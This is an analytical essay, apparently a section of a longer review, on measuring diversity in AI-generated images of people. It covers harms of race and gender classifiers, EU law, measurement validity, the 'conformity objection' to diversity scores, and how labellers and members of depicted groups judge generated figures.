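A classifier built for generated faces can still harm real people if someone later uses it on them. A program that sorts generated faces by race will usually sort photographs of job applicants too. Keyes recommends that designers not build gender recognition at all, and this advice still has some force when the builder intends to classify only generated people, because the builder can't control how others use a published tool.

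An audit adds more to this danger if it produces a new tool that others can misuse. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini, a general-purpose model that would have been available anyway, so their classification probably added little risk. A team adds considerably more if it trains a new race classifier, shows that it works well and releases it publicly. Human labelling produces no new program to misuse, unless somebody trains one on the labels.

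These harms are separate from those caused by the generated images themselves. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, points out that a generator constructs representations of people, while a face-recognition system misclassifies individuals. An auditor of a generator therefore needs to know which faces it produces when the prompt doesn't specify them. Balestri requested 3,200 photorealistic images from two commercial generators with prompts such as "a person" and "someone", and more than 96% of the results were white. If this is a harm, it is a representational one, and it can occur without any image being mislabeled. But Balestri needed automated face analysis to document it. An auditor who refuses to label generated people because labels can harm also gives up the most direct way to find out whom a generator leaves out.

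### When there is a real person behind the picture

The reassurance that nobody gets hurt holds only if the figure really is invented. In three kinds of case it isn't, or not entirely.

If a woman uploads her portrait and asks an image generator to put her in an office, the result is still a picture of her, even though it is partly generated. A classifier that labels it male misgenders her. This remains true if the generator redraws every pixel, as long as the picture is meant to show her. If she asks for a stranger with her haircut, the picture is not of her. When it's unclear whether a picture is of her, it is sensible to treat it as one if people who know her would recognise her.

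Memorised training photographs are harder to deal with, because the auditor may not know about them. If an auditor generates 1,000 pictures of "a teacher", one of them may be a near-copy of a photograph of a real trans woman. If a classifier labels it "male" and the auditor prints it in a table of examples, her colleagues could recognise her next to a label that misgenders her and perhaps outs her. The risk to her is small while the picture remains unpublished, so it makes sense to check for copies before publication, at least among the few images that an audit prints.

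Resemblance is not a reliable guide for avatars, because a user may ask for one that looks nothing like them and still be represented by it whenever they post or play. One of Hamidi and colleagues' participants valued this, saying that he could control his avatar online but couldn't control everything in real life. If a classifier mislabels his avatar and the platform addresses him as a woman, it misgenders him in a place where he had managed to avoid it. A platform that wants to know how many of its avatars represent women can avoid this by simply asking their users.

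How an image was made therefore matters less than whether it represents a real person. A photograph, a memorised face and a cartoon avatar can each represent one, and when they do, the four harms in the table that require a real person become possible again.

### Diversity without the people

Generated faces raise a different worry because they involve no real people. Developers use artificial faces to train and test facial recognition. Photographs of a wide range of people are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems, so developers generate the missing faces instead. Whitney and Norman (2024) warn in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that this invites *diversity-washing*, in which a dataset only superficially answers the criticism that it leaves people out.

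They saw in their own work how this could happen. One of them had used commercial software to create faces for an evaluation of facial recognition, and had asked it to assign race at random. The first dataset looked diverse and had equal numbers of men and women. Closer inspection showed that most of the faces were white and that the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

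Their other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 artificial faces made from scans of 511 real people, or almost 200 faces per scan. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and there were even fewer of several other groups, including Black women. All the Black men in the dataset are therefore variations on 30 faces, with different hair, expressions and clothes. Counting labels would not reveal this, because each variation is labeled as another Black man.

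Consent is the other half of their argument. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data, usually in cases based on a lack of consent. A company that trains its model on artificial faces may have no one's consent to obtain, even if the model later misidentifies real shoppers. Regulators would then have to show that the use itself was unfair, which Whitney and Norman consider less certain. They add that artificial faces are often derived from real ones, which become difficult to trace.

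Whitney and Norman write about datasets for facial recognition, so applying their argument to diversity scores is an extension. Part of it transfers well. A developer can choose the prompts, run the classifier, adjust the generator until the labels reach 50/50 and announce the result without speaking to anyone from the groups being counted, so an improved score is no evidence that those groups had any influence. Other parts transfer less well. A facial recognition system trained on 30 Black men may fail real Black men at a border, whereas a generated picture of a doctor doesn't identify anyone. A developer using a diversity score could also let members of the groups choose the categories, label the images and set the target.

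A good reply is that with invented faces, no real person has to hand over a portrait, have strangers guess their race or end up in a database that the police can search. This matters most for small and vulnerable groups, because a more representative collection of photographs makes their members easier to find. Whitney and Norman accept some of this. They believe that their own evaluation, which was meant to keep unfounded claims about facial recognition out of criminal justice, required artificial faces, but they don't think this is true in general. They propose letting the groups concerned create the artificial data that represents them.

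The reply is limited because invented faces can show whether a classifier agrees with viewers, but not whether it agrees with the people it classifies, who don't exist. Testing that requires real people who have described themselves. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which Sony AI released in 2025, shows that this is feasible. It contains about 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people who consented to this use and were paid. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, and they can withdraw their images later.

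A benchmark with self-reported labels is the better choice for testing software that will classify real people, but a less obvious choice for testing software that will label generated people. A classifier that matched everyone's self-description would have to label some people against their appearance, while an auditor who wants to know what viewers see in a generated picture needs labels that match appearance.

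### Where European law draws the line

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that "categorise individually natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) "based on their biometric data" to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images, that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if five conditions are all met.

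Wholly generated people fail at least two of these conditions, because they aren't natural persons and a picture of them contains nobody's biometric data. Labelling generated doctors by race therefore seems to fall outside the ban. This is an interpretation of the wording, because the article doesn't mention generated faces. The European Commission explains how it understands the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but these are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

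*Recital 30*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts the lawful labelling of biometric datasets. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, describes the exemption as covering lawfully acquired datasets. A company that labels lawfully acquired photographs by race to train a classifier could thus be within the law. If a customer then used the classifier to infer job applicants' race, that use would probably fall under the ban, even if the developer had intended the classifier only for generated faces.

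The ban in Article 5(1)(g) does not list gender. Recital 16 names sex and age among the categories into which a biometric system might sort people, but the ban covers neither. The ticket machines in Berlin would not have violated the ban by guessing which passengers were women. Most of the harms that Hamidi and colleagues' participants feared concern gender, so the ban gives real people little protection against them, though other rules may protect them.

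The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. On the most natural reading, "female" or "Black" is not personal data when it describes a figure who doesn't exist. The same label does relate to an identifiable person when it is attached to an edited portrait or to an avatar that belongs to a user's account. The GDPR protects data that reveal racial or ethnic origin more strictly than most other personal data. A memorised face would also be personal data if someone could identify the person, so an auditor might hold sensitive information about a real teacher while believing that all 1,000 teachers were invented.

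## What a diversity score could measure, and the conformity objection

A diversity score can mislead the people who use it, even if labelling a doctor in a generated image wrongs nobody. A developer who sees "30% women" may take the number as a fact about women, about viewers or about the classifier, and each interpretation needs different evidence.

Social scientists know this problem well, because they can't directly observe much of what they study, such as social class or a teacher's skill. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought methods from social science to computer science. One of its examples is software that selects US patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but used the cost of care as a stand-in. Black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access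 to care, so the software could have predicted costs perfectly and still picked the wrong people. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, separate four levels of measurement. For the 100 generated doctors they would look like this:

- the *background concept* is everything that people might mean by the diversity of the doctors;
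- the *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, such as "the share of figures whom adult viewers in the US would call women";
- the *instruments* are the classifier and the formula;
- the *measurement* is the resulting number, such as 0.88 bits.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments without defining the concept precisely. Readers then struggle to tell whether two teams with different scores disagree about what diversity is or about how to count it. Skipping the definition also shuts out non-specialists, such as a nurse who can easily argue about whether a diversity score should include age but would find it much harder to dispute the design of a classifier.

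### Four kinds of validity

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, of which four matter most for diversity scores. None gives a simple pass or fail, and a score can be valid for one purpose but not another.

A score has *content validity* if it covers all the relevant parts of the construct, and only those. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025), a paper about text datasets, gives the example of a dialect diversity measure that covers only a small subset of the major dialects. Scores for generated images of people can have similar gaps because of how researchers handle unclear cases. In *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), annotators entered a dash when an image showed no clear markers of an attribute, and the calculation left that image out. Under this rule, a gender score would leave out every androgynous doctor.

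A diversity score must also account for combinations of gender and race. If a batch contains 50 white women and 50 Black men, separate gender and race scores will both show an even split, although the batch contains no Black women or white men. Image datasets have a related problem. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024) reports that the summary statistics dataset creators publish don't consistently match the kinds of diversity they gave as the reason for the dataset.

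*Convergent validity* is a measure's agreement with validated measures of the same construct. If a classifier labels 30 of 100 pictured doctors female, an auditor can show the same pictures to a large panel of viewers and compare their labels with the classifier's. Such checks are often missing, according to *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025).

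Agreement between two classifiers is weaker evidence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with a poorly validated measure can give a false sense of security. Their example is software that predicts whether defendants will commit new crimes. Programs that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes would probably agree with each other even where the arrest records are misleading. Two race classifiers trained on photographs of similar people could likewise agree where both are wrong.

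A score has *discriminant validity* if it stays the same when things it isn't meant to measure change. If a developer dims the lighting in every picture and the measured share of Black doctors rises, the score partly measures lighting. Clothes are a harder case because viewers also use them to judge gender. Wu and colleagues report that several generators tend to put women in skirts and men in suits, and a classifier that uses the whole image may treat a suit as evidence that the person is a man. This is partly legitimate if the score should reflect viewers' impressions. But if the classifier outputs "male" for a woman in a suit whom every viewer sees as a woman, the score partly measures clothing instead of perceived gender.

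*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the score. A score could describe viewers' impressions accurately and still do harm when developers use it as a target. Jacobs and Wallach include this kind of validity because measurements can change how people understand the construct being measured. For instance, a developer who aims for "20% Hispanic" may come to think "Hispanic" means one recognisable look.

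### Four candidate constructs

The share of doctors labelled female could measure at least four things:

| Construct | What "30% women" would mean | Evidence against this reading |
|---|---|---|
| How viewers would sort the images | Viewers would call 30 of the 100 figures women | A panel of viewers sorts the same images differently |
| Similarity to the classifier's training faces | 30 figures look more like the training photographs labelled female than like those labelled male | Classifiers trained on very different photographs give the same share |
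| Presence of social groups | Women make up 30% of the doctors shown | The same method miscounts real women who look atypical |
| Conformity to expected appearance | 30 figures look the way people expect women to look | Atypical figures count for their group as readily as typical ones |

An auditor can test how much a score depends on the training faces by labeling the same images with classifiers trained on different photographs. Since the images stay the same, any change in the share comes from the classifiers. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, did something similar with real photographs, training one classifier on each of four widely used face datasets with equivalent race categories (White, Black, East Asian and South Asian). The classifier trained on one dataset, BFW, matched the annotators' labels for 90% of the BFW faces held back from training, but for an average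 of only 72% of faces in the other three datasets.

A method doesn't measure the presence of social groups if it often contradicts what real people say about their own gender or race. Agreement with real people would be weaker evidence that the method works for generated images, because the people in those images have no self-reported gender or race to compare with the labels.

Viewers' sorting and conformity are the hardest constructs to separate, because viewers sort people by how they expect men and women to look. One could generate two batches of 50 figures whom every viewer calls women, and give one batch longer hair and more make-up, so that viewers' sorting is the same for both. If the score is higher for the batch with more make-up, it measures conformity beyond what viewers' sorting requires. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* recommends this general kind of check, in which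 researchers test a measure on sets they already know to differ.

### The conformity objection

A Filipino nurse whom most strangers take for Latina still counts as Asian if her hospital asks its staff about their race. A generated nurse with exactly the same face counts as Latina, because nobody can ask her. So a generated person, unlike a real person who can be asked, counts for a group only if they look the way observers expect its members to look.

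This is the conformity objection to diversity scores, and it doesn't depend on classifiers making mistakes. A classifier that agreed with viewers about every picture would still apply their expectations and count the generated nurse as Latina.

If generated people have only perceived attributes, the generated nurse isn't Filipino, and the count of Asian people hasn't missed anyone. But the objection can be about ranges of appearance instead, without claiming that she is really Filipino. Real Filipinos look many different ways, and strangers recognise only some of those looks as Filipino or Asian. If a generator produced the whole range, only the recognisable part would raise its Asian share.

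The problem gets worse when the target comes from a census, because the census figure includes people who look atypical. Suppose that 200 of a city's 1,000 nurses report that they are Hispanic. Viewers who see only the nurses' faces recognise 150 of the 200 as Hispanic and mistake 16 of the other 800 for Hispanic. If a generator reproduced all 1,000 faces exactly, viewers would label 16.6% of them Hispanic, and an auditor would report a shortfall against the 20% target. The developer could reach the target by replacing 34 of the 50 unrecognised Hispanic faces with faces that have the expected look, but the pictures would then resemble the city's nurses less.

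These numbers are invented. The size of the effect depends on how often a group's members look the way people expect. It is probably small for a count of women and men, since strangers recognise most people's gender. It could be large for Hispanic people because, as Mucher and colleagues point out, people often associate one appearance with the category.

Counts of photographs have the same defect when the labels come from strangers, as they do for most large face datasets.

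### Faces on the wrong side of the boundary

For example, a very simple classifier averages the photographs of each group and assigns every new image to the group with the nearest average. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels generated people this way, using averages from photographs of people who reported their own race and gender.

If a single number represents each face, and the average is 0 for group A and 10 for group B, the boundary lies halfway, at 5. An image at 4 counts as group A and an image at 6 counts as group B.

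Now suppose that group B looks more varied than group A, and that both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 4 for B and 2 for A. Out of 1,000 people from each group, about 106 members of B fall below 5 and get the label A, while about 6 members of A fall above 5 and get the label B. An even mix therefore scores 55% A and 45% B. The rule mislabels more members of the more varied group because it uses only the groups' averages, not their spread.

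Self-reports could restore the 106 real members of B to their group, but no evidence could do this for generated people with the same faces.

Modern classifiers draw much more complicated boundaries, which can help. If a classifier mislabels some members of B because its training data contained nobody like them, developers can add photographs of similar people. But where some members of A and B look alike, no boundary can put all of them in the right group. Better training data can therefore address only part of the conformity objection, because developers can't remove the overlap between groups.

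A simple count treats all images on B's side of the boundary equally, so figures at 6, 10 and 14 each count as one member of B. The count therefore requires a minimum of conformity, but a figure that looks more typical than that adds no more to the count.

### Which ethnic groups fit the categories

Khan and Fu also looked for signs that race categories in face datasets rest on stereotypes. They collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, with two groups from each of four regions, and had their four classifiers label every face. They measured the classifiers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters.

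| Region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

In Khan and Fu's large datasets, agreement was highest for the Black category, averaging 0.78, compared with 0.62 for White. They think this is because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people, not because Black people are easier to classify, and the Ethiopian result supports this explanation. They suggest that the datasets may draw heavily on people in the US, where most of the African diaspora has roots in West or Central Africa.

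The classifiers could also disagree because each had seen too few faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four datasets, even with only a third of the data each, these classifiers agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did. This suggests that the datasets use different rules for assigning people to categories.

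The ethnic comparison is small, with 27 to 49 faces per group, and Khan and Fu chose the faces by hand from sources such as festival pictures, travel photography and lists of public figures. Low agreement means that the classifiers labelled Ethiopian faces inconsistently, not that all of them excluded Ethiopians from the Black category. A generated doctor who looks Ethiopian might therefore count as Black in one audit and not in another. The experiment compares classifiers, so it is better evidence about similarity to training faces than about what viewers expect. Still, it shows that the loss at the boundary falls mainly on particular ethnic groups rather than at random.

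### Scores that use probabilities

Many classifiers also output a probability for each label. Some scores and training rewards use these probabilities instead of counting labels, and this changes which figures score well.

In the example with groups A and B, a common formula based on squared distances from the two averages gives

p(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 5))

where x is the number for the face. The probability is 0.73 for a figure at 6, 0.993 at 10 and 0.9999 at 14. It keeps rising past 10, the average appearance of group B, because the face becomes ever less like group A. A generator trained to maximise this probability would therefore gain from exaggerating the features that distinguish B from A. The gain beyond 10 is tiny, so most of the pressure falls on figures near the boundary. A reward for closeness to B's average would peak at 10 instead, and would pull every figure towards the same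 average face.

Onoda and colleagues multiply the probability for a perceived race by the probability for a perceived gender. A figure with a probability of 0.9 for Black and 0.5 for female scores 0.45 as a Black woman and 0.45 as a Black man. A figure with 0.99 for both Black and female scores 0.98 as a Black woman. A generator that must produce a high-scoring image in that category will do better with the second kind of figure. Whether it produces caricatures depends on the rest of the training, which may penalise unnatural pictures.

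An average of probabilities has a different weakness. Take two batches of ten generated doctors, and let the classifier output the probability that each doctor is female:

- In the clear-cut batch, five doctors get 0.99 and five get 0.01.
- In the androgynous batch, all ten get 0.5.

The mean is 0.5 for both batches, so both get a perfect balance score if the score is based on the mean, with a parity gap of 0 and an entropy of 1 bit. But viewers would probably see five women and five men in the clear-cut batch, and ten people whose gender they can't easily tell in the androgynous one. Counting labels doesn't help much, because if each androgynous doctor got 0.51 instead of 0.5, the classifier would label all ten female, and the entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.

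The entropy of each individual prediction does differ between the batches, averaging 0.08 bits in the clear-cut batch and 1 bit in the androgynous batch. A developer could therefore reward a generator for both balance across the batch and certainty about each image, but that reward would favour the clear-cut batch and penalise androgynous faces.

It is also unclear what a classifier score of 0.5 means. Half of viewers might see a woman and half a man, every viewer might be unsure, or every viewer might see a woman but the classifier has never processed a similar face. We can't tell these cases apart without asking viewers.

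### Equal shares of identical faces

Two sets of 100 generated doctors might each have 50 figures labelled Black and 50 labelled White. In the varied set, the Black doctors differ in their features, skin tone, age and hair, while in the uniform set they are near-copies of one man. Every formula based only on the shares of the labels gives both sets the same score, and if the target is equal shares, that score is the best possible. Khan and Fu similarly argue that a dataset can have equal numbers in every racial category and still leave out the people who don't fit the stereotypes.

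Khan and Fu also apply the conformity objection to a program that turned blurry photographs of minorities into sharp pictures of White faces. One proposed remedy was to train on racially balanced data. They object that a program trained this way might turn a blurry Ethiopian face into a sharp face of the "correct" race that no longer looked Ethiopian.

A separate measure of within-group variety can distinguish the varied set from the uniform one. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) used SDXL to generate 1,000 images per race and calculated each image's average similarity to the others of the same race. White faces varied more than the faces of other races. However, the similarity figures relied on the study's own race classifier, which may discard differences within a race because it has learned to tell races apart. Checking the result with viewers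 or a general face model would be useful.

Measuring variety within each label also doesn't fully answer the conformity objection. If the classifier labels atypical members of B as A, their faces add to A's variety instead of B's. And 50 figures with the same label can differ in age, hair and pose but still all have the one look that viewers expect.

### When viewers' perception is the right construct

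The conformity objection has a good reply. Many people care about diversity in generated images because the images can affect what viewers believe. Smith and colleagues see a potential for harm when images shift ideas of what is typical, and they cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world. Someone looking at 100 generated doctors can judge their gender only by their appearance. If she takes one of them for a man, that picture won't persuade her that women become doctors, even if many real women look like that. So if the concern is what viewers see, it is correct not to count that doctor as a woman.

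This reply justifies counting viewers' impressions, and using a classifier only to the extent that it matches them. An auditor who relies on it must also say which viewers. Khan and Fu note that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil, so viewers in Chicago and Salvador could perceive different racial distributions in the same 100 doctors.

The reply also doesn't justify looking at shares alone. A reader who sees the uniform set may conclude that Black people become doctors, but also that Black doctors all look the same. Anyone who worries about what people learn from images has reason to care about both conclusions, and the share of Black doctors is relevant only to the first.

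The reply is weakest where viewers' own expectations are stereotyped. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), many participants valued diversity, but they often expected familiar or stereotypical depictions of skin tone, gender, age and cultural markers. They also saw settings and props as important carriers of stereotypes. A developer could therefore get more figures recognised as Native American by adding headdresses, which Luccioni and colleagues had already noticed in generated images. The higher count would accurately reflect what viewers saw, but the pictures would be more stereotyped. Such pictures could also narrow viewers' expectations, so that people recognise even fewer atypical faces in future. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible if images can change what people believe to be typical.

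A caption can give readers information that a person's appearance doesn't. If a textbook shows someone who doesn't look typically Ethiopian above the words "Dr. Tesfaye, a surgeon from Ethiopia", readers learn about both who becomes a surgeon and how Ethiopians can look. A diversity score computed from the picture alone would reflect neither.

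## How observers label generated people and how members of the depicted groups judge them

If a diversity score is meant to record what viewers see, someone has to look at the pictures and label them. In many studies, the labelers are people paid to do small tasks online, or the researchers themselves.

### How closely labellers agree

Balakrishnan and colleagues claim that different observers see the same things in a generated face, based on about half a million answers from paid online workers. The workers rated 13,000 faces, one attribute at a time, with five workers answering each question. For gender, they chose one of five steps between male and female. On a scale of length 1, the five ratings of a typical face had a standard deviation near 0.1 for most attributes. Five ratings on a five-step scale have this standard deviation when four workers choose the same step and the fifth chooses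 the one next to it.

In a pilot, nine workers rated a series of 13 faces that changed gradually from one to the next. Most ratings of each face again fell on one step of the scale or on two neighbouring ones. This suggests that people can agree about an in-between face if the scale has a step for it.

For their test of gender classifiers, though, Balakrishnan and colleagues dropped faces that looked fake, had middling hair length, or had average ratings near the middle of the scale for gender or skin tone, leaving 5,713 of 8,000. This makes sense for a test that needs clear right answers, but the results then don't apply to people who look androgynous.

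Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, labelled their images themselves. They asked three generators for portraits of "a friendly person", "a poor person" and so on, 408 images from each, to see whether the adjectives brought stereotypes with them. Their instructions ask for a quick first impression and offer four options for gender:

- female, if viewers would probably perceive the person as female or feminine;
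- male, if viewers would probably perceive the person as male or masculine;
- gender neutral, if the person could pass for either, or for neither;
- no gender information, for example because the face isn't visible.

Many schemes use a single label for people who look androgynous and people whose gender can't be judged from the image. An androgynous doctor and a doctor seen from behind would both get this label, but only the androgynous doctor adds to the range of people in the pictures.

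Fraser and colleagues report Cohen's kappa for each generator and attribute:

| Generator | Gender | Skin colour | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Midjourney | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

They chose skin colour over race because they considered it more objective, yet it produced the lowest agreement overall. They attribute this to the lighting in the pictures and to skin colour being a continuous range, whereas few figures were ambiguous in gender. Their instructions also used a Scandinavian, a Filipino and an African person as examples of light, medium and dark skin. A labeller who thinks a figure looks Filipino may therefore choose "medium" without looking closely at the skin.

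Fraser and colleagues averaged the three judgements for each image. Two votes for darker skin (+1) and one for medium (0) give 0.67. An average preserves some of the disagreement that a majority vote would discard, but different combinations of votes can produce the same average. If they coded gender the same way, three votes for "gender neutral" would give 0, and so would one vote each for male, female and gender neutral.

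People find it harder to agree on race when there are many categories. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), online workers labelled 1,000 photographs from the FairFace collection, and their labels matched FairFace's 76% of the time. The researchers merged FairFace's seven categories into Black, white and "Non-Black or Non-white", and found that fewer categories made the labels more consistent. The workers agreed more because they no longer had to make the distinctions they found hard. But the third category puts Indian, Korean and Mexican faces together, so the labels can't show whether a generator ever generates an Indian person.

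Naik and Nushi kept all seven categories but showed their workers 37 example photographs with FairFace's labels. Such examples probably improve agreement too, but partly by teaching workers FairFace's conventions, so the workers' labels are weaker evidence of what people see without training.

### Agreement about stereotyped figures

The highest agreement on gender comes from *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025), which tests whether naming both men and women in a German prompt changes the images a generator produces. German traditionally uses the masculine job title for mixed groups (*Geologen*, geologists), but it also has a pair form that names both (*Geologen und Geologinnen*). Böckling and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 for pictures of groups in 50 scientific and technical occupations and 20 social ones, using both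 German forms and English. With the pair form, the share of women in images of the scientific and technical jobs rose from 28% to 37% for DALL-E 3 and from 17% to 47% for FLUX.1.

The three authors independently labelled the figures as male, female or unknown. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was about 0.93 for a single labeller. They attribute this agreement mainly to the generators' clear, stereotypical depictions of men and women. DALL-E 3 gave women skirts, long hair and high heels, and men beards and suits. FLUX.1's pictures were more varied, and the authors disagreed about them more often.

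Labellers may agree closely because the generator produces only figures that are easy to label. Suppose that two labellers always agree on stereotypical figures and agree on 60% of the others. If 70% of a generator's figures are stereotypical, the labellers agree 88% of the time. If the developer retrains the generator until 98% are stereotypical, agreement rises to 99%. A reader who took agreement as a sign of quality would trust the second set of labels more, even though the labellers are no better at their task.

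Low agreement among labellers doesn't show that the images are varied. Fraser and colleagues found the lowest agreement for Stable Diffusion, which they attributed to its less realistic pictures. An auditor who wanted to know how well labellers handle unusual figures would have to include such figures on purpose and report the agreement for them separately.

Böckling and colleagues rarely saw a figure who combined features that people associate with different genders. They think these figures are more likely to result from errors in image generation than from an attempt at diversity. That may be true of DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1, but real people also combine such features. If a developer removed these figures as errors, labellers would agree more often, but the images would leave out people who look like this.

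### Clothes, hair and perceived race

Experiments in psychology suggest that the rest of a picture, not just the face, affects which race labellers see. MacLin and Malpass (2001), in *Racial Categorization of Faces*, changed only the hair on faces that could pass for either Black or Hispanic, and people's judgements of race changed with it.

In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) tested whether clothing affects how people classify faces by race. They used a computer to blend White and Black faces to different degrees and showed them in either a business suit or a janitor's uniform. Participants were more likely to call a face Black when it was shown with the uniform and White when it was shown with the suit. The effect was strongest for faces that were hard to classify.

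People may interpret generated images in a similar way. In interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, participants used bodily features as shortcuts for inferring a figure's identity. One said of a figure with certain clothes and a beard, "I'll probably just take it that way." This evidence is anecdotal, whereas Freeman and colleagues held the faces constant.

The effect of clothes on a diversity score matters most when an audit compares occupations. As an invented example, suppose that a generator uses the same 100 faces for janitors and for chief executives. Viewers would call 50 of the faces White and 30 Black whatever the clothes, and the other 20 are ambiguous. If viewers call 14 of the 20 Black in a janitor's uniform but only 6 in a suit, the audit will report that 44% of the janitors and 36% of the chief executives are Black, a gap of 8 percentage points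 that comes entirely from the clothes. The real effect would depend on how many faces are ambiguous.

Whether the gap is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to record what viewers see, the score is correct, because viewers do see fewer Black chief executives. If it is meant to measure which faces the generator gives to each occupation, the gap is an artefact. A developer could close the gap by replacing eight of the chief executives whom viewers call White with figures who look unmistakably Black, but then the two occupations would no longer have the same faces. A Black chief executive would also have to look more typical of the group than a Black janitor to be counted as Black, so the conformity objection is stronger for high-status jobs.

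Audits of this kind are common, and this effect may slightly influence some of their results. Fraser and colleagues found that all three generators tended to draw darker-skinned men for "a poor person". The generators probably associate poverty with dark skin, but labellers who see ragged clothes may also be quicker to choose "darker". Researchers could check this by having one group label the full pictures and another label only the faces. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how much clothes and background contribute, although most face crops would still include some hair.

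### Whose perception the labels record

Fraser and colleagues aimed to label figures as an average viewer would perceive them. They describe themselves as three women in their thirties and forties with lighter to medium skin and degrees from Western universities, and they acknowledge that their backgrounds may have biased the labels.

In *"Draw an Ugly Person"* (Kwon, Yun and colleagues, 2025), four researchers at a South Korean institute labelled 624 images with ethnic categories based on US census standards. They found that four generators mostly drew older white men for unflattering adjectives such as "cruel". Because the labellers work in South Korea but used US-based categories, it is unclear which country's viewers the labels represent.

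Agreement within one team or pool of workers can't show whether viewers elsewhere would choose the same labels. Testing that would require viewers in several countries to label the same generated images of people.

The rule for combining labels can also remove a minority's perceptions. Suppose one in five workers would see the generated nurse as Southeast Asian, though most strangers see her as Latina. Under Naik and Nushi's rule, which requires two of three workers to agree, she would be labelled Southeast Asian only about 10% of the time. If an auditor recruited only workers from Manila, the label might change.

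The instructions for doubtful cases also affect how labellers describe the images. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) asked labellers to record a non-white person only if they were confident that they saw one. They note that people tend to read ambiguous figures as the default, and cite evidence that people see yellow emojis as white. Their rule probably makes the images seem whiter than if doubtful cases had a separate category.

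Viewers can also share a consistent prejudice. Maluleke and colleagues asked workers which of two faces was more likely to be fake, and used the answers to rank image quality. Images of white people ranked higher than images of Black people, including among real photographs. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from the workers, the photographs or both. If it came from the workers, a developer who used their answers to measure image quality would have a reason to generate fewer Black people.

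### What South Asian participants saw

Members of a depicted group often judge different things than labellers do. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, brought together 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh, including academics, museum workers and artists. Each person attended two 90-minute discussions with others from the same country. Between the discussions, participants proposed prompts. The researchers generated images for 120 prompts, and at the second discussion each participant examined four images for each of four or five prompts.

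The participants didn't expect a single correct picture of a South Asian family, but they noticed details that a race label would miss. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh thought the family generated for "South Asian family" wore Indian clothes. Bangladeshi participants also thought the pattern and styling of saris looked Indian. In pictures of Bangladesh's war of independence, the soldiers wore turbans, and one participant thought they looked more like Indian soldiers.

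Labellers using FairFace's categories might well agree that everyone in these pictures is "Indian", the list's only South Asian category. A diversity score based on those labels would then count the Bangladeshi family as included, while Bangladeshi viewers would say that the generator had shown Indians instead. The viewers object mainly to the clothes, so the two groups could disagree even when looking at the same faces.

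Participants also objected to pictures that represented their country correctly but too narrowly. One participant noted that in the pictures generated for "Political protest in Pakistan", all the men wore shalwar kameez (a long shirt over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps. Nobody wore Western clothes, although many Pakistani men do. Another participant worried about the effect on people's self-image: "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are".

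A developer could respond by dressing half the protesters in shirts and jeans. But if clothes influence which group viewers see, some people outside Pakistan would be less likely to recognise the men as Pakistani or even South Asian. The pictures would become more accurate by the participants' standard, but foreign labellers would agree with each other less often, and the measured share of South Asians might also fall. Researchers could easily test this by showing labellers the same faces in different clothes.

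The problem is greatest for groups that have no distinctive appearance. Dalits are at the bottom of the Indian caste hierarchy, and their caste isn't visible in their faces. A Dalit academic in one of the Indian groups found that pictures of a Dalit person's daily life suggested dirt, hardship and poverty, and left out the community's songs and dances. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the festival of lights, the result looked to her like an upper-caste celebration.

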